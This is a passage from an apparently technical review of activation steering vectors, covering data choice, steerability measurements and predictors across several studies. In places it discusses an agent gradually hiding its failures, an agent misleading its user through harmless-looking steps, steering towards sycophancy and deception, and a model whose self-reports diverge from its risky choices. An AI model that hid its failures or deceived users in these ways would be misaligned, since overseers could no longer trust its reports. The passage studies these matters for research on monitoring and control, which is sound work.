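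For a style such as fantasy, the choice of negative set probably matters more than the choice of method. Mean-centring against general text removes the shared offset but leaves differences in length and subject. A language model can produce a better negative set by rewriting the positive examples in a plain style, which creates matched pairs where none existed. Summaries suit this approach well, because the same article can have a simple or technical summary, or a cheerful or gloomy one. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries and found steering effective.

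Dunefsky and Cohan's experiments suggest that optimisation is the only method in the table with much chance of working from a single instance. Another option is to have a language model write 50 variations on the instance, then compute a mean difference from them. However, the variations would share the original's peculiarities, so averaging would not remove them.

### Descriptions and ratings

The persona pipeline needs only a description of the behaviour, provided the model will act it out when told to. Dictionary features, word vectors and HyperSteer don't require the model to act out the behaviour, but most of their successes have been with topics and simple styles.

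Researchers may be able to tell in advance which dictionary features are worth trying. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares how well a feature steers with how closely other directions in the dictionary resemble its own. The strongest rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.49, so this measure could help narrow down a list of candidates, but they would still need to be tested. How strongly features tend to be active together did not predict steering reliably.

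For behaviours that come in degrees, the mean difference needs a cut-off, and one in the middle of the scale separates a text rated 49 from a text rated 51. Using only the highest and lowest ratings avoids this but discards examples. A third option is to weight each activation hᵢ by how far its rating yᵢ lies from the average rating ȳ:

v = [(y₁ − ȳ)h₁ + … + (yₙ − ȳ)hₙ]/n

The formula extends the mean difference to graded ratings. If every rating is 0 or 1, it gives the ordinary mean difference multiplied by r(1 − r), where r is the share of examples rated 1, so the direction is unchanged.

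Weighting examples by their ratings can reintroduce a topic imbalance that balanced sets had avoided. In the four-point example, suppose raters give both negative examples 0, the positive cookery example 1 and the positive law example 2. The weighted vector is then (1.375, 0.25), which points 10 degrees towards law, although each set contains one example on each topic.

The grades can also come from the model's own probabilities. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over for a reward while risking a loss. For each layout of cards, they calculated the expected number of cards the model would turn over. For example, a model that gives 5 cards a probability of 0.25 and 10 cards a probability of 0.75 has an expected number of 8.75.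 They then split the layouts into two sets by this number and computed a mean difference, so nobody had to write or label any text.

### Long tasks and unnoticed behaviours

If an agent gradually begins to hide its failures while working on a program for several hours, each run counts as one independent example, however many tokens it contains. Collecting 100 positive and 100 negative examples would therefore require 200 complete runs.

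Averaging the activations over each run would also weaken the signal from the behaviour. If the behaviour occupies 2% of the tokens in the positive runs and none in the negative ones, the mean difference shrinks to a fiftieth of its length, as if 98% of the positive labels were wrong. An accidental difference between the tasks could easily be larger.

It is better to label the specific passages where the behaviour occurs, as Venhoff and colleagues did for backtracking within longer reasoning. This works only if the behaviour occurs at identifiable points. An agent might mislead its user through many steps that are each harmless on their own, in which case there may be no single activation that represents the deception.

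Even a good vector may cause more harm over a long task than in a short answer. If steering causes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, a task with 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest is Lu and colleagues' work on long conversations, where a direction derived from short role-play answers helped prevent harmful drift. Kocielnik and colleagues measured only single decisions and list this among their limitations.

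Unsupervised search can turn up candidates for behaviours that nobody has noticed. Once a person recognises one, they can optimise a steering vector using that instance, or describe the behaviour and expand the description into examples.

Scoring outputs for a long list of behaviours can also reveal unexpected side effects, but only among behaviours that someone thought to list. Ong and colleagues scored steered answers for all 67 of their behaviours, whichever one they were steering towards. Depending on the model, each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

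### Forty behaviours in two models

Steering can fail even with the right kind of data. Tan and colleagues ran the first large test of this in 2024, computing mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from the model-written evaluations. They used 40% of each dataset for extraction, which is 400 pairs for a typical dataset of 1,000 questions. By the estimates above, that is more than enough for most behaviours.

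They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the average margin between the two answers, and fitted a straight line:

margin ≈ a + Sα

The slope S is the steerability. For example, if the margin rises from −1 at the lowest strength to 2 at the highest, S is 1. A slope near zero means the vector has almost no effect on average, and a negative slope means it tends to steer the model in the opposite direction to the one intended.

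Steerability varied widely between behaviours, and some hardly responded at all. It also varied between inputs for the same behaviour. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour. For myopic reward, the inputs fell into two clusters that responded differently, a difference that can't be seen in a single average.

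Tan and colleagues found that behaviours ranked similarly by steerability in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when they added instructions for or against the behaviour to the test prompts. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are a small sample, and a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in rank unexplained. Still, a behaviour that was hard to steer in one model will probably be hard to steer in another.

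Tan and colleagues suggest three reasons why steering may fail on a particular dataset: the examples may be poor, the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction in its activations, or one name may cover several behaviours. Better data would fix the first problem, and splitting the behaviour into parts might fix the third. Neither would help if the model has no suitable direction.

The added instructions also made it possible to test whether vectors work on new kinds of prompt. Behaviours that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two kinds of prompt, although this relationship was weak. It could still limit how useful steering is, because people often want to steer a model towards something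 it does not normally do.

### Two checks before steering

Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the extraction activations, which anyone can check without generating steered text. They used two measures.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference dᵢ and the steering vector v:

agreement = average of (dᵢ·v)/(‖dᵢ‖‖v‖)

Separation asks how far apart the two sets lie along v. To compute it, take h·v for every activation, which gives one number per example, and then

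d′ = |positive mean − negative mean| / √(½ × (positive variance + negative variance))

In the four-point example, v is (3,0). With the first pairing, both differences point in the same direction as v, so the agreement is 1. With the second pairing, the cosines are 0.71 and 0.89, and the agreement is 0.80. Separation does not depend on the pairing. Dividing h·v by the length of v, which does not affect d′, gives 3 and 5 for the positive examples and 1 and 1 for the negative ones. The means are 4 and 1, the variances are 1 and 0, and d′ is 3/√½, or about 4.2.

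Across 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat, behaviours with higher agreement tended to have a larger average steering effect (rank correlation 0.76) and a smaller share of anti-steerable inputs (−0.78). Separation also correlated significantly with both outcomes, and its correlation with agreement was 0.71. Because the two measures overlap a good deal, someone with unpaired examples can use separation alone.

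Part of the 0.76 follows from the arithmetic. The average of dᵢ·v/‖v‖ is exactly ‖v‖, so if the differences all have similar lengths,

agreement ≈ ‖v‖ / (typical length of a difference)

Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios imply agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Scattered differences therefore produce a shorter v, and this alone makes the effect smaller at the same steering strength. The correlation with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because it depends much more on which way the answer moves than on how far.

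Both measures are inflated in small samples because v contains some of each example's own noise. Even if the differences were pure noise, ten pairs would give an average agreement of about 1/√10, or 0.32, which is higher than the least steerable behaviours scored with real data. This bias can be avoided by computing each pair's cosine with a vector built from the other pairs, and d′ on examples not used for v.

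Agreement can also be misleading across different kinds of prompt. Shared instructions raise it without clearly improving steering, and answer letters lower it. So the measure is best for comparing behaviours, datasets or layers when the prompt format is the same.

A high probe score does not replace these checks. For Braun's less steerable behaviours, the positive and negative activations overlapped along v, yet a linear discriminant could separate them almost completely. Ong and colleagues trained probes on graded judge scores for all 67 behaviours, including those for which no steering vector worked, and many of the probes were accurate.

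Braun tested these predictors on multiple-choice questions at one layer of one model, and does not claim that low agreement causes steering to fail. There is also no established cut-off below which a vector is not worth testing. The predictors are mainly useful for deciding which of several candidate vectors to test first.

### Fifty behaviours of five kinds

In November 2025, Bas and Novak asked whether steering works better for some kinds of behaviour than others. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours of five kinds and compared the results with telling the model to adopt the behaviour. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, that GPT-4.1 gave for four of the five kinds.

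| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For the fifth kind, style and formatting, steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at writing in capitals. Makwana got good results for capitals with a different method and model, so the weaker results here may be partly because Bas and Novak steered every behaviour at layer 15.

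Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make a model more anxious or more flattering, but it cannot supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. This explanation is plausible and fits the very poor results for public figures.

The evidence for the rest of the ranking is weaker. It compares steering with prompting, not with the unsteered model, which may already score highly on some personality traits, as Feng and colleagues' model did on dependability. Bas and Novak's search over steering strengths also gave a different order, in which archetypes and formatting peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both comparisons.

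Steered answers were also less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Across all behaviours, they averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting. Some of the vectors that produced a trait most clearly may therefore have done so in answers too irrelevant or incoherent to be useful.

Bas and Novak found no relationship between steering success and the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples (r = −0.045). They did not divide the gap by how much the examples vary, as Braun's d′ does, so the two findings may not conflict. For example, a gap of 3 is large if the examples vary by 1 and small if they vary by 10.

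### What a model says and what it does

Most of these tests measure what a model says. In the model-written evaluations, the model answers questions such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now. In other tests, judge models rate whether its answer sounds extraverted. Neither kind of test requires the model to act on its answer. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same vectors change both a model's description of itself and its choices.

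The researchers studied risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The choices came from the card task and a similar task in which the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The self-descriptions came from a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. The researchers compared nine extraction methods, which drew their examples from four sources.

The table shows the median effect of each source, in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average in the intended direction.

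| Source of the examples | Methods | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that do not mention risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the descriptions and the Big Five profiles changed the models' self-reports but not their choices. They passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 choice tests. Raising the steering strength did not help. One of these methods was a version of the persona pipeline.

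Vectors from the models' own choices, by contrast, passed all 16 tests of choices but had little effect on the questionnaires. They kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues applied a vector from one task to the other. These vectors seem to represent turning over more cards, or pumping more air, rather than a general appetite for risk. The layouts may also contribute. A model presumably turns over more cards when the odds are better, so the two sets could differ in the odds as well as in the model's boldness.

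Steering vectors built from instructions appeared to change both choices and self-descriptions, but much of their effect on choices came from simpler cues. For example, "flip as many cards as possible" is a request for a large number as well as for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 vectors for such cues, including wording about quantities and the format of the answer, and removed the components along these vectors from each steering vector. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on choices, which could not be distinguished from the effect of random vectors at any strength tested. The vectors built from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect.

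The directions for choices and for self-descriptions were nearly perpendicular. Removing everything the own-choice vectors shared with the self-description vectors left 92% of their effect on choices. Adding one vector of each kind together moved choices and self-descriptions the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-description vector moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

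This result covers one trait in four fairly small models, and other traits may behave differently. The distinction between what a model says and what it does hardly matters for some behaviours, such as flattery, where examples of flattering text are examples of the behaviour. But a vector extracted from labelled statements a model makes about its own caution, honesty or ambition may not change how it acts. Anyone who wants to change an agent's decisions should extract the vector from decisions and test it on decisions, preferably in more than one task. Examples of decisions are harder to collect than text, especially when each one requires a long run.
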